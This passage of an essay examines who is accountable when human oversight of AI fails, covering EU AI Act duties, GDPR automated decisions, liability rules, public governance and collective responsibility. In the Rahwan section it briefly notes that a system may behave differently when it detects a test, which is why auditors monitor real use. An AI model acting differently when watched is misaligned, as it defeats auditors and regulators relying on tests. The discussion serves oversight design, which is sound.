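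*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes deployers who read the provider's duties and conclude that oversight is "the vendor's job". McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody specifies who the overseer is or how a company should set up the role. The Act names no job title, but the four things it requires an overseer to have are a usable test. If the drone company were subject to Article 26, it could hardly claim that a woman overseeing twenty drones with a hold button that didn't work had the necessary authority and support.

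A weaker duty applies to AI in general. Since an amendment in July 2026, companies must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A company still cannot assign an untrained overseer to a high-risk system, because Article 26 separately requires overseers to have the necessary competence.

Neither article imposes a duty on the overseer personally. The Act's penalties apply to "operators", which covers providers, deployers, importers and distributors but not their employees. Fines for breaching either article can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. An overseer who ignores an alert may breach her employment contract, but only her employer can be liable under Article 26. The exception is an overseer who is also the deployer, such as a self-employed recruiter who buys a hiring tool and checks its rankings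 herself.

Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that when regulators require a task no human can reliably perform, they make a breach of duty inevitable, and the overseer takes the blame for it. The danger of misplaced blame is real, but the argument does not fit Article 14, which requires providers to make systems that people can effectively oversee. If nobody could oversee a system, the natural conclusion is that the provider may not sell it as it stands. Regulators may be unwilling to draw that conclusion about a popular product.

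### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal nine days before that date, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. According to its preamble, the duties were postponed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

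Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, as are further units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. But a private bank that installs a credit-scoring system in November 2027 might never have to meet Article 26 for that system, unless its design changes significantly. The exemption gives providers a reason to release systems early and avoid redesigning them, even if the design makes oversight difficult.

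The drone overseer would benefit from Article 14 only indirectly, because the EU mostly leaves civil aviation to aviation law. The amending regulation requires the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components.

### How a reviewer takes a decision outside Article 22

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already treats decisions differently depending on whether a human took part. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based *solely* on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects on them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, describes this as a prohibition with limited exceptions. An organisation may take such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. If it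 relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

The word "solely" means that Article 22 does not apply if a human actually takes the decision. The person affected then loses the right to ask for a human, because one has already been involved. This is fair only if the human considered the case instead of just clicking "approve", so European data protection authorities hold that a token reviewer does not count. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) summarises similar draft guidelines from the Commission on the AI Act, under which adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in fact overturn its output.

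The Court of Justice of the EU went further in its December 2023 ruling on the credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency how it had scored her, it told her the score and outlined the method but kept the details secret.

The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, people in her position could be left without an explanation, because the agency could deny having decided anything and the lender, which did decide, would not know enough about the score to explain it. According to the German court that referred the case, an insufficient score led to refusal almost every time.

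After this ruling, a company cannot assume that putting a human at the end of a process takes the earlier steps outside Article 22. The court set no figure for when a lender draws "strongly" on a score. A high refusal rate is not conclusive, because people with low scores may also have low incomes, and a careful loan officer might have refused them anyway. Better evidence would come from comparing applicants just above and just below the lender's cut-off score, who should otherwise be very similar. If the lender approves 85 per cent of those just above it and 10 per cent of those just below, the score is determining its decisions.

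The Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early draft from the member states dropped this change. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states agreed their position in October 2026, but negotiations could not begin until the European Parliament had settled its own. The existing text applies until negotiations finish.

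The UK has tried to define the human's part more precisely. Under its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision resulted from profiling, and ministers can make regulations about which cases count. The Act permits many more solely automated decisions than the EU does, as long as people can have a human intervene and can contest the result.

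California has the most specific test. Its privacy agency has written rules, binding from January 2027, for technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business escapes them only if a human reviewer

1. knows how to interpret and use the output,
2. reviews and analyses the output along with any other relevant information, and
3. has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

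A reviewer who never opens the applicant's file fails the second condition, regardless of their job description. This may rarely affect banks, though, because California's privacy statute exempts personal data that federal financial privacy law already covers.

These tests can detect a review that is only a formality, but they don't measure how many errors a sincere reviewer catches. The clinicians in the knee experiment would probably have passed every test, even on the scans where they abandoned a correct diagnosis because of the AI's advice.

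### Who pays for an injury

A breach of the AI Act can lead to a fine, but the fine does not go to the victim. The man whom drone 14 injured would have to seek compensation another way.

The most helpful law for the man is the EU's new Product Liability Directive. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. He would have to prove that the drone was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone had been careless.

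Software defects are difficult to prove without seeing the code, so courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. Htin describes a further rule that courts must presume the AI caused the harm if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove. The claimant must still show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely, and the manufacturer can rebut the presumption.

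The directive also addresses the fear that overseers shield manufacturers. A manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced because someone else's act or omission contributed to the damage. If a defective drone comes down on the man while the overseer is reading a message, the provider still owes the man full compensation, though it may try to recover part of the money from the deployer afterwards. If the overseer is also the victim, as when a driver supervises their own car, a court can reduce the compensation for the victim's own fault.

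The directive rarely applies to deployers unless they have substantially modified the product. It covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination on their own. Much of the harm that AI does in offices falls into these excluded categories.

A second proposal, the *AI Liability Directive*, would have helped with some of them. The Commission put it forward in 2022 to cover claims based on fault. If a deployer of a high-risk system had failed to use or monitor it as instructed, a court could have presumed, under certain conditions, that this failure led to the harmful output. People harmed by poor oversight would then have had a fairly direct route to compensation. The Commission withdrew the proposal from its work programme in February 2025, and Bauer notes that it has no successor. Anyone harmed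 by poor oversight must now prove the causal link under national law, usually without such a presumption.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This blocks the simplest legal version of the responsibility gap, in which a company avoids liability by blaming the machine. The company can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, which is the main premise of Matthias's argument. It can also present evidence that someone else was at fault, and the overseer is an obvious candidate.

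### Negligence by the overseer, the deployer or the provider

Where no special statute helps, an injured person in a common-law country will usually sue for negligence. Courts ask whether the defendant took reasonable care. Htin builds on a formula by the American judge Learned Hand, under which failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Since a precaution rarely removes a danger completely, P should be the amount by which it lowers the probability.

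Suppose the drone company could put a second overseer on every shift for €60,000 a year, cutting the yearly chance of a serious injury from 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent. If such an injury would cost €4 million, this would reduce the expected cost of injuries by 0.025 × €4 million, or €100,000 a year. The second overseer costs less than that, so under this test the company is negligent if it does without one. It would not be negligent if the extra cover cost €150,000 a year.

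The formula gives different results for the three possible defendants. The *overseer* could only watch the screen and press the button. She could not hire a colleague or lengthen a two-second alert. If she was watching a film, she was negligent, although her employer would normally pay the damages.

A deployer can be negligent even if its overseer did nothing wrong. Htin wants courts to find a breach of duty when a company puts a person in the loop without designing the work around human abilities or training her for the system's failures. Courts could do this under existing principles, since understaffing and poor training are familiar forms of negligence. The main difficulty is evidence, because someone has to calculate what another overseer would have prevented, and the company holds the data.

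For the *provider*, Htin proposes presuming negligence after an unexplained harm unless the developer can show that it followed a recognised standard for managing AI risks, such as the one from the US standards agency NIST. This would help victims who cannot inspect a system. But complying with a standard for documents and procedures does little to show whether an ordinary person could have noticed that drone 14 had mistaken a man for grass. A test with real overseers would be better evidence of care.

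Htin also argues that the formula breaks down when AI detects patterns that people cannot see. If software finds tumours this way, the doctor's burden of checking it "approaches infinity", so nobody has been negligent. This reasoning excuses the doctor but not the hospital, whose burden is finite because it can test the software on a few hundred patients whose diagnoses it already knows.

### One refused loan

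Marta applies to her bank for a €15,000 loan in March 2028. The bank runs her details through a system that a scoring company released two months earlier. She gets a low score because the company has attributed another woman's unpaid debt to her. A loan officer could override the score, and Marta's file contains a letter explaining the mistake, but the officer has ninety applications to get through and confirms the refusal after forty seconds. Marta borrows elsewhere and pays €1,200 more in interest.

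The scoring company is the provider, the bank is the deployer and the loan officer is the overseer. They owe the following:

| Who | What they owe | To whom | Under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring company | A system that bank staff can understand and override | The bank, with regulators enforcing it | AI Act, Article 14 |
| Bank | A competent loan officer with authority and support; monitoring and logs | Regulators | AI Act, Article 26 |
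| Bank | Notice that it used AI, and an explanation | Marta | AI Act, Articles 26 and 86 |
| Scoring company | Accurate data, and the Article 22 safeguards if its score counts as a decision | Marta | GDPR |
| Loan officer | Careful work | The bank | Employment contract |

Marta should begin by asking for an explanation. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, people can require a deployer to explain the main elements of a decision and the role that a high-risk system listed in Annex III played in it. The right covers decisions that seriously affect them and that they think harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, points out that people who don't know why they were refused can't challenge the refusal and will struggle to claim compensation. The Austrian Sozialministerium's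 *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) also mentions the difficulty of claiming compensation.

An essay hosted by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expresses doubt that Article 86 will add much, because the GDPR already contains a similar right. The Court of Justice confirmed in 2025 that the GDPR right entitles people to an explanation of the procedure and principles behind an automated credit assessment. But that right applies to solely automated decisions, while Article 86 also covers decisions that a human takes on the basis of an AI's output. Article 86 therefore matters most where human oversight is real. If the loan officer had read the whole file and still refused Marta, she would probably have had to rely on it.

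If the bank had refused her in December 2026, her legal position would have been weaker. The Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86. The amending regulation kept that date but postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and it is doubtful whether the Article 86 right has any effect without those rules.

Even in 2028, the bank may not be able to give a good answer. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, observes that the organisation with the duty to explain often doesn't hold the evidence. Its records may show an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not which version of the model ran or which thresholds applied. Marta might learn that her score was 412 and the cut-off was 450, but not learn about the debt, which is what she needs to know.

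If she does, her claim to the €1,200 rests mainly on the GDPR, which lets people recover financial and other damage from an organisation that broke its rules. The company processed inaccurate data about her. If the bank almost never lends below the cut-off, the score also counts as an automated decision, and the company needs one of the exceptions in Article 22 to justify it. She must prove the damage and that the breach caused it, which should be possible if she can show that the bank would have lent to her without the false debt.

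Her other legal options are weaker. The Product Liability Directive does not cover her purely financial loss. Negligence law is also cautious about financial loss, and a bank has no general duty to lend. Her best negligence claim would be against whoever recorded the debt. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court upheld £8,000 in damages for Richard Durkin, whom a bank had carelessly reported to credit agencies as a defaulter.

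The loan officer almost certainly owes Marta nothing legally, even though the officer is the only person she has met and the only one who had the letter on their desk. The bank can discipline the officer for missing the letter, but a regulator should ask who decided that the officer had enough time to read ninety applications a day.

### Whether the organisation stays as accountable as before

One could conclude that an overseer is a safeguard, and that an organisation is just as responsible for its system after appointing one. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) title one section of their book, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, "Oversight Is Not Accountability".

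Much of the law supports this. Article 26 requires deployers to provide overseers but leaves their other legal duties in place. A manufacturer must compensate an injured person in full even if an overseer could have prevented the accident. In 2024, the Court of Justice held that a company cannot avoid paying compensation for a GDPR breach merely by showing that an employee failed to follow instructions. The bank therefore could not defend itself against a claim by Marta by arguing that its officer should have opened the file.

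But an overseer can change an organisation's legal obligations in at least three ways. If a person genuinely reviews a decision, Article 22 does not apply, so the organisation no longer has to offer the safeguards it requires. A provider that specifies sensible oversight measures for the deployer can blame the deployer for ignoring them. And where a court divides damages according to fault, as the jury did between McGee and Tesla, an overseer's carelessness may reduce the company's share. That reduction is worth a lot to a manufacturer whose customers do the overseeing, but little to a company whose overseer is its own employee, since the company generally pays the employee's share as well.

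So the view is right when the overseer is on the organisation's own staff, but much less reliable when the overseer works for another company or is a member of the public. Organisations that sell autonomous systems have a financial reason to prefer overseers from outside their own staff.

### The penalty-ceiling model

If oversight is often poor, larger penalties might improve it. Bauer offers a formal model of how large they can usefully be. These penalties are sums that a firm selling human-checked AI work promises to pay its client if the work fails, not fines on overseers.

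Bauer starts from the problem that nobody can see whether human oversight works. A client can check that a firm has appointed and trained someone, but not that this person would catch a mistake. A firm's promise to pay for failures can show whether its oversight works, because a firm with useless overseers would have to pay too often. The promised sum must be large enough for this to work. If v is the value of the job and θ is the probability that the client can prove a failure when one occurs, the sum must be at least v/θ to fully compensate the client on average.

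The sum must also be one that the firm can afford and that a court will enforce. If the firm's capital, including insurance, is ℓ times the value of the job, and courts enforce up to m times that value, the promise works only if

1/θ ≤ the smaller of ℓ and m.

If the job is worth €10,000 and the client can prove 60 per cent of failures, the firm must promise to pay about €16,700. A court that enforces no more than the actual loss will award only €10,000, and the client can no longer use the promise to tell good firms from bad ones. The required sum rises further if the client checks the work with software built on the same AI model, because that software is likely to miss the same errors.

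English courts can enforce a promised sum above the client's actual loss if it is not out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the client. Bauer supposes that effective human oversight could be such an interest. But in the model, courts recognise it only if the market already rewards firms for effective oversight. That requires firms to promise large sums, and their promises are credible only if courts enforce them. Two stable outcomes are therefore possible. If everyone expects courts to enforce large sums, firms promise them, and courts can then see the interest and enforce the promises. The other outcome arises when everyone expects courts to award no more than the actual loss, because large promises are then not credible and courts never see an interest that would justify enforcing them.

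Bauer sets the tipping point for England at 1.77 times the loss. A long enough withdrawal of insurance can push the enforceable multiple below that point, and restoring the insurance then does not bring the multiple back up. In one simulation, the multiple was still 1.00 thirty periods after cover returned. For the United States and Austria, the model has only the lower stable level.

A computer has checked the core of the mathematics, so the doubts concern its assumptions. Bauer chose the numbers to fit legal sources rather than estimating them from data, and knows of no court that has recognised this interest. The parties may also be able to avoid the trap easily by drafting the payment as an ordinary term of the contract, to which the rule on penalties does not apply. A client could also find out whether oversight works without a financial promise, by insisting on a test like Anthropic's,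 which inserted dangerous commands into its testers' sessions and counted refusals.

Bauer's limit on what a firm can afford is simpler to apply to an overseer. A loan officer with €20,000 in savings cannot pay for a €4 million accident, so raising a personal penalty beyond €20,000 gives the victim nothing more. A higher penalty also wouldn't help the officer read ninety files a day. The bank has far more money to lose, and it can hire a second officer to share the work.

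## Oversight by society: public values, collective decisions and shared responsibility

A second officer helps when the first has too little time, but not when people disagree about what the system should do. Suppose the city that hired the drone company to carry defibrillators has to decide how the software ranks emergency calls. Under a *fast* rule, four-fifths of residents wait four minutes, and the fifth who live in a poor district on the edge of the city wait nine, so the average is five. Under an *equal* rule, the company keeps more drones near the edge, and everyone waits six. The fast rule probably saves more lives, but it leaves the poor district worse off. The overseer could watch every flight perfectly and still not know which rule is right, and nobody has given her the authority to choose.

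### Human-in-the-loop plus a social contract

Rahwan proposed society-in-the-loop (SITL) for systems that affect many people with competing interests. He sums it up as "SITL = HITL + Social Contract", where HITL stands for human-in-the-loop. A pilot who watches an autopilot serves a goal that everyone on board shares. When interests compete, society must also agree on how to trade one value against another, such as security against privacy, and on who benefits and who loses. The idea of a social contract comes from philosophers such as Hobbes and Rousseau, who thought a government's power was legitimate only if the governed consented to it. Rahwan thinks algorithms now have comparable power over parts of people's lives, whether or not a government runs them.

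The public would not watch individual flights. Rahwan compares its part to the feedback people give on laws and regulations, which is much slower. In the city, it might work like this:

1. *State the value.* Residents hear from doctors and engineers, and conclude that no district should wait much longer than the others.
2. *Turn it into a rule.* Engineers need a number, so the council decides that no district's average wait may exceed one and a half times the city's. The fast rule fails, because nine minutes is 1.8 times five.
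3. *Check compliance.* An auditor compares arrival times by district every month, and the council revises the rule if it works badly.

Rahwan sees obstacles at every step. Lawyers and ethicists are good at spotting moral dangers, but they can't always say what they want in terms an engineer can use, and even "fairness" has many mathematical definitions. Harm to third parties is hard to measure. A speed limit is a single number a regulator can adjust, but many small design choices in a self-driving car's software shift risk between passengers and pedestrians, and the balance may shift again as the software learns. Reading the source code reveals little about how a learning system behaves, so auditors have to study what it does. The system may behave differently when it detects a test, as some cars did in emissions tests, so Rahwan wants auditors to monitor it in real use too. Values also change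 along with technology, as expectations of privacy have with smartphones.

A further difficulty is how to settle the trade-off. Rahwan mentions methods that combine people's preferences, such as voting. He also mentions a proposal by Derek Leben, based on the philosophy of John Rawls, to program self-driving cars as rational people would if they did not know whether they would be passengers or pedestrians. Leben thinks such people would make the worst outcome as mild as possible. In the city, that reasoning favours the equal rule, while a vote in which residents followed their own interests would go four to one for the fast rule. The choice of procedure therefore largely determines the answer, and Rahwan leaves open who should choose the procedure.

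### What four attempts changed

Rahwan helped run the best-known attempt to collect public values, a website called the Moral Machine. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports that visitors from 233 countries and territories made 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Visitors tended to prefer saving people over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old.

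Carmakers did not have to follow these preferences, and it is unclear how much weight they deserve. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* describes earlier studies of nearly 2,000 people, in which participants said that a car ought to value occupants and pedestrians equally, but that they would rather buy one that put its occupants first. A survey cannot settle whether their views as citizens or their preferences as customers should count.

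Germany used a 14-member commission, which reported on automated driving in 2017. Futurium's *Researchers want to use this tool to learn how machine intelligence can make moral decisions* quotes its rule for unavoidable accidents, which forbids "any influence on the decision according to personal features" such as age or sex. This rule conflicts with the website visitors' preference for the young. The transport ministry adopted the recommendation, and in 2021 the German parliament wrote a similar ban into road traffic law. The commission therefore had more effect on the law than the website's 40 million clicks. Its members were appointed, but voters can remove the politicians who adopted the rule, and nobody had elected the website's visitors either.

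AI companies have also asked the public about the rules their models follow. In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results and later added one of the principles, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its commercial models. In 2025 OpenAI compared the views of about 1,000 people from several countries with its own rules and changed some of the rules. In both cases the public had some influence but no control, because the company chose the questions and decided which answers to adopt.

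Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up a standing Oversight Board to review its decisions about what people may post. Meta has promised to obey the board's rulings on individual posts, but it can reject its wider recommendations. In a 2022 case, Meta had wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of forbidden images, and its software then removed copies of the cartoon automatically. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98 per cent won, yet the cartoon stayed in the bank until the board took up the case. Reviewers who dealt with one appeal at a time had kept correcting the same mistake without removing its cause. But the board's power is limited to such cases. When Meta loosened its rules on hateful content in January 2025, the board could only criticise it, that April, for announcing the changes hastily.

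| Attempt | Who decided | Who was bound | Who answered for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine | Nobody; visitors gave opinions | Nobody | The researchers, for their survey |
| German commission | Ministry and parliament, on the commission's advice | Makers of autonomous vehicles | Politicians for the rule, manufacturers for following it |
| Public input into AI rules | The company | Nobody outside it, and the company only while it chose | The company |
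| Meta's Oversight Board | The board on posts, Meta on policy | Meta, on individual posts | The board for its rulings, Meta for its policies |

The number of people consulted seems to have mattered much less than whether someone with the authority to make binding decisions adopted the result and could be questioned about it.

### Which gaps the public can narrow

Social oversight helps most with one of the four responsibility gaps, the gap in public accountability, where officials cannot explain what programmers and data analysts have decided. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite private contractors who could not or would not explain why welfare allocation systems in some US states failed.

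The city's limit on waiting times would give councillors a standard for questioning the company. If waits in the poor district average eight minutes while the city's average is five, councillors can demand an explanation without understanding the code. But they can enforce the value produced by the consultation only if the contract entitles them to the arrival times and lets them penalise the company.

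Social oversight can also narrow part of the active responsibility gap, which concerns duties to prevent harm. Once the council has published a waiting time limit for each district, a manager can no longer think her only job is to shorten the average wait. But a public rule does little for people who know their duty but can't fulfil it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of soldiers who know they must use an AI weapon lawfully but have had too little training or cannot resist pressure from their superiors.

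It does less for the other two gaps. A clear standard makes it easier to blame a company that ignores it, but if the company complies and a patient dies anyway, there may be nobody to blame. A widow who asks why the drone came late could learn that the city had chosen equal waiting times over a shorter average wait. But someone would still have to tell her, and she could not learn from the rule why the software sent the drone to the wrong address.

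### Distrust as a reply to the critics

Critics can object that public support for a policy doesn't justify it. Lazar and Klein (2018) called for more than survey results in their response to the Moral Machine, *Why we need more than just data to create ethical driverless cars*. If most residents thought that poor people should wait longer because they pay less tax, that would not make it fair. Rahwan discusses a related complaint by the journalist Walter Lippmann that public opinion "does not reason, investigate, invent, persuade, bargain or settle". Rahwan accepts that people cannot be experts on every policy, but he replies that experts can't dictate a society's values either. His reply is fair, since doctors can estimate how many lives a minute saves without being better than other people at weighing those lives against equality, but it doesn't show that a majority will weigh them well.

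A minority can also be outvoted every time. Four-fifths of the city's residents gain from the fast rule, so a public vote could leave the poor district worse off than a conscientious official's decision would.

Firms can consult the public to appear responsive, then publish a report and carry on as before. Even sincere efforts can lose their effect over time. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) warns that organisations turn principles into logs, checklists and formal authorisations, which may "merely demonstrate control on paper".

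Johann Laux, who with Kevin Baum separated approving a decision from correcting it, has a proposal that answers some of these objections. He calls it *institutionalised distrust*. It builds on an observation by the sociologist Piotr Sztompka that democracies earn trust by assuming that people in power may fail or cheat, and by providing elections and courts in case they do. Laux derives six principles for overseeing AI, mainly in public institutions. In the city, they might mean the following:

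- *Justification*: the city shows, preferably with tests, that its oversight works.
- *Periodical mandates*: auditors rotate, so that none depends on pleasing the company.
- *Collective decisions*: several people decide, since one may be biased or corrupt.
- *Limited powers*: no single body makes the rules, applies them and hears the complaints.
- *Justiciability and accountability*: people harmed by a decision can appeal or go to court.
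- *Transparency*: the city publishes how the oversight works and how well it performs.

A right of appeal helps minorities because a resident with a legal claim does not have to win a vote. Requiring evidence makes it harder to use consultation to avoid responsibility. On an Oxford Internet Institute podcast in February 2026, Laux said that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop, and that this trust is misplaced if the human is ineffective. He said an organisation can give its overseer two sheets of instructions and treat the requirement as met, but it would have to test her to find out whether the instructions work. He conceded that such testing is slow and costly.

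The principles can conflict, since auditors who rotate have less time to become expert. They also do not determine what a fair waiting time is. One objection to the principle of collective decisions is that when everybody has approved a rule, there may be nobody to answer for it.

### Three reviewers and two questions

Suppose the city appoints a panel of three to decide whether the drone company may release new flight software. The panel holds one vote on whether the software is safe and another on whether it is lawful, and the company may release it if a majority votes yes each time.

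| Reviewer | Safe? | Lawful? | Would release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Omar | Yes | No | No |
| Petra | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 2–1 |

The panel therefore approves software that two of its three members would refuse. If a drone then injures someone, Omar and Petra can truthfully say they thought the company should not release the software, and Ines can say that the decision was the panel's. The philosopher Philip Pettit described a starker version with three questions, in which each member says no to a different one. A majority says yes to each question, although every member would refuse overall. Pettit concluded that none of the members could be held responsible.

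Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, disagree. On their account, people are responsible for an outcome if they acted autonomously, contributed causally to it, and had a reasonable alternative that would have made them less likely to contribute. Omar had such an alternative, because he could have voted no on safety as well. That vote would then have gone 2–1 the other way, and the panel would have refused. So there is no responsibility gap, provided that members may vote tactically.

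But Omar believed that the software was safe. If the reviewers had to vote honestly, each of them had only one permissible vote, and the responsibility gap returns. Honesty matters on a safety panel because engineers and courts may later rely on its records. A better solution is to have the members vote on the release itself after answering both questions. Omar and Petra could then vote against it without lying, and anyone who voted for it could not claim to have wanted something else.

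### Gaps, fragmentation or a dictator

Braham and van Hees also prove a general result, for which they define three properties of a decision procedure:

- It is *complete* if it never leaves a gap, meaning that for every feature of the outcome at least one person is responsible.
- It is *uniform* if everyone who is responsible for some feature is responsible for exactly the same features. Otherwise responsibility is *fragmented*.
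- It is *dictatorial* if one person can force any outcome, whatever the others do.

They show that a procedure that is both complete and uniform must be dictatorial. A panel without a dictator will therefore produce either a gap or fragmentation in some possible cases.

They illustrate fragmentation with a hiring committee that ties three ways between Ben and Alice, both theorists, and Charlie, an econometrician. The chair breaks the tie in Ben's favour. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for appointing a theorist but not for appointing a man. The member who voted for Charlie is responsible for appointing a man but not for appointing a theorist, and the chair is responsible for both. Similarly, a reviewer who voted to release the drone software only in the suburbs might share responsibility for its release but not for flights over the city centre.

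The theorem requires at least three possible outcomes, so it doesn't cover a plain choice between release and refusal. It also treats every feature of an outcome as relevant, however trivial, and it shows that the problem can arise, not that it arises in every vote. Braham and van Hees prefer fragmentation to gaps because gaps could let culpable managers escape, and they mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal. This seems right, but fragmentation gives people who want to avoid blame plenty to argue about. A panel that accepts it should at least publish each member's votes and reasons, since otherwise nobody can tell who is responsible for what.

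Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, use a stricter test, which counts people as responsible only if, at some point, they could have prevented the outcome whatever anyone else did. If the three reviewers vote at the same time, none of them passes this test, because even if Omar votes no twice, the other two can outvote him. Naumov and Tao prove that when everyone knows what has happened so far, a procedure has no responsibility gaps only if it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that however the decision unfolds, at some point one person could settle it either way alone.

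In one example, a dean can decide a matter personally or pass it to a committee of three, which votes by paper ballot. The dean is always responsible for the decision, while none of the committee members is ever individually responsible. By the same reasoning, a drone company manager who could have refused to release the software but referred the question to a citizens' panel remains responsible for the release, however many citizens approved it.

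The strict test is less convincing about failures to act. In another of Naumov and Tao's examples, a president orders a missile launch, and two officers must turn their keys together. If one refuses, nobody is responsible under the test for the missiles staying in their silos, because neither officer could have guaranteed a launch. Yet that officer's refusal prevented the launch. The two people who must confirm a biometric match under the AI Act are in the same position. Under the test, both are responsible for acting on a false match, but neither is responsible for carelessly rejecting a true one. Braham and van Hees's test, which requires only that someone could have made the outcome less likely, suits such cases better.

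One might also want exactly one person to be responsible. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) shows that when people decide in turn and can see what the others have done, the only way to avoid shared responsibility is again an elected dictatorship. If there are only two people, one must be a dictator from the start. The US Constitution allows shared responsibility. If the president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure because each could have made it law. If Kiener is right that two people can each be fully answerable for the same harm, sharing responsibility is not a serious defect, and a panel has little reason to give one member all the power just to avoid it.

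When nobody is directly responsible for an outcome, somebody may still be at fault for leaving nobody responsible. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, call this *second-order* responsibility. For example, a conference reviewer who never reads an assigned paper is directly responsible, but if the chair never assigned the paper to anyone, the chair is responsible for the lack of a responsible reviewer. They prove that when n people each act once, in turn, and together break a rule, somebody is always responsible at level n or lower. High levels would be hard to use in practice, but the second is useful for panels. If every member of a panel can say that they could not have stopped the release, second-order responsibility applies to whoever designed the panel.

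The city could avoid such a design by having the panel advise and a named official decide. The official could accept or refuse the panel's advice and would have to publish reasons. In Braham and van Hees's terms, that official is a dictator, but only over a single decision. Laux's principles would add a fixed term and a right of appeal. The official would also need enough time and information to disagree with the panel. Otherwise, they would be in the same position as the overseer with the two-second alert.

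## Aviation and nuclear power: licensed operators inside certified systems

Airlines and nuclear plants have for decades given named people the authority to halt operations. A captain can refuse to take off, and a senior reactor operator can shut down a plant that produces roughly a million dollars' worth of electricity a day. Regulators have examined the machines they work with in detail, and the organisations they work for have safety duties of their own. Both industries need these other safeguards because appointing a competent overseer is not enough to make a dangerous machine safe.

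### The captain's authority and its limits

Under US flight rules, the *pilot in command* is directly responsible for the aircraft and has final authority over its operation. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break any flight rule to the extent the emergency requires, but must explain this in writing if the FAA asks. The pilot also decides whether the aircraft is fit to fly, so a captain who doubts a sensor can refuse to take off, whereas the drone overseer takes charge of twenty aircraft that are already in the air.

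The captain's authority does not cancel the duties of other parties. At large US airlines, the captain and a dispatcher on the ground are jointly responsible for planning the flight, and either can stop it from leaving. The airline needs its own operating certificate and must run a safety management system, a standing process for finding and addressing hazards. The manufacturer must convince the FAA that the design is safe before selling the aircraft to an airline.

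Two design rules for large aeroplanes matter most here. The first is that no single equipment failure may cause a catastrophe, and regulators expect any combination of failures that would cause one to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The second is that cockpit equipment must behave predictably, let pilots intervene in a way that suits the task, and help them manage their own mistakes. Elish complained that no certificate covers the way crew and software interact. The FAA added the second rule in 2013, so this complaint fits the Airbus in the Air France crash, a type that regulators approved in the 1990s, better than it fits newer designs.

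Pilots also practise for the failures they are expected to handle. A US airline pilot normally needs 1,500 hours of flying experience and a qualification for the type of aircraft they fly. They then return to a simulator at least once a year to practise handling engine fires and other emergencies they may never face on a real flight.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how these safeguards can fail. Boeing added a function called MCAS that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing, under business pressure, argued to regulators that the system's good record on a military tanker was sufficient evidence of its safety, although the airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about. Boeing's safety assessment also assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within seconds. After two crashes killed 346 people,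 the NTSB found that Boeing had tested this assumption in simulators without the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off.

Boeing had counted the pilots as a safeguard without testing them in the situation they would face. The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors and can no longer push the nose down repeatedly. Pilots also received new training, but nobody proposed training alone as the remedy.

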